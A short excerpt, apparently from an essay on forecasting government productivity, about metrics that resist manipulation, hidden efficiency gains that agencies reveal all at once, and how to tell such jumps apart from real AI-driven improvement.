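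The best indicators come from people who gain nothing by changing them. A forecaster studying emergency waits in English hospitals would have done better to ask patients than to trust the official figures. For a benefits office, she could combine claimants' records of their waits with independent checks on a random sample of decisions. The checks would show more errors if the office cut waiting times by deciding carelessly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026) covers public data for assessing AI's impact on the wider economy.

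Forecasters should also allow for gains that appear all at once. Staff might hide small improvements for years until a budget crisis, a new director or a believable promise leads them to reveal them. Suppose an agency's productivity normally grows by 0.5 percent a year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that it will reveal a hidden gain of another 10 percent. The most likely growth next year is still 0.5 percent, but the mean forecast is 1.5 percent, and the chance of a jump within five years is about 41 percent.

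A forecaster who saw the jump could check whether the agency had recently changed its software before concluding that AI had just improved and predicting another 10 percent for the following year. If the agency had changed only its targets or its budget, she should expect growth to fall back to 0.5 percent once the stored gain had all appeared in its output. Even if every American agency revealed a 10 percent gain in the same year, the combined gain would be only about 1.1 percent of GDP.
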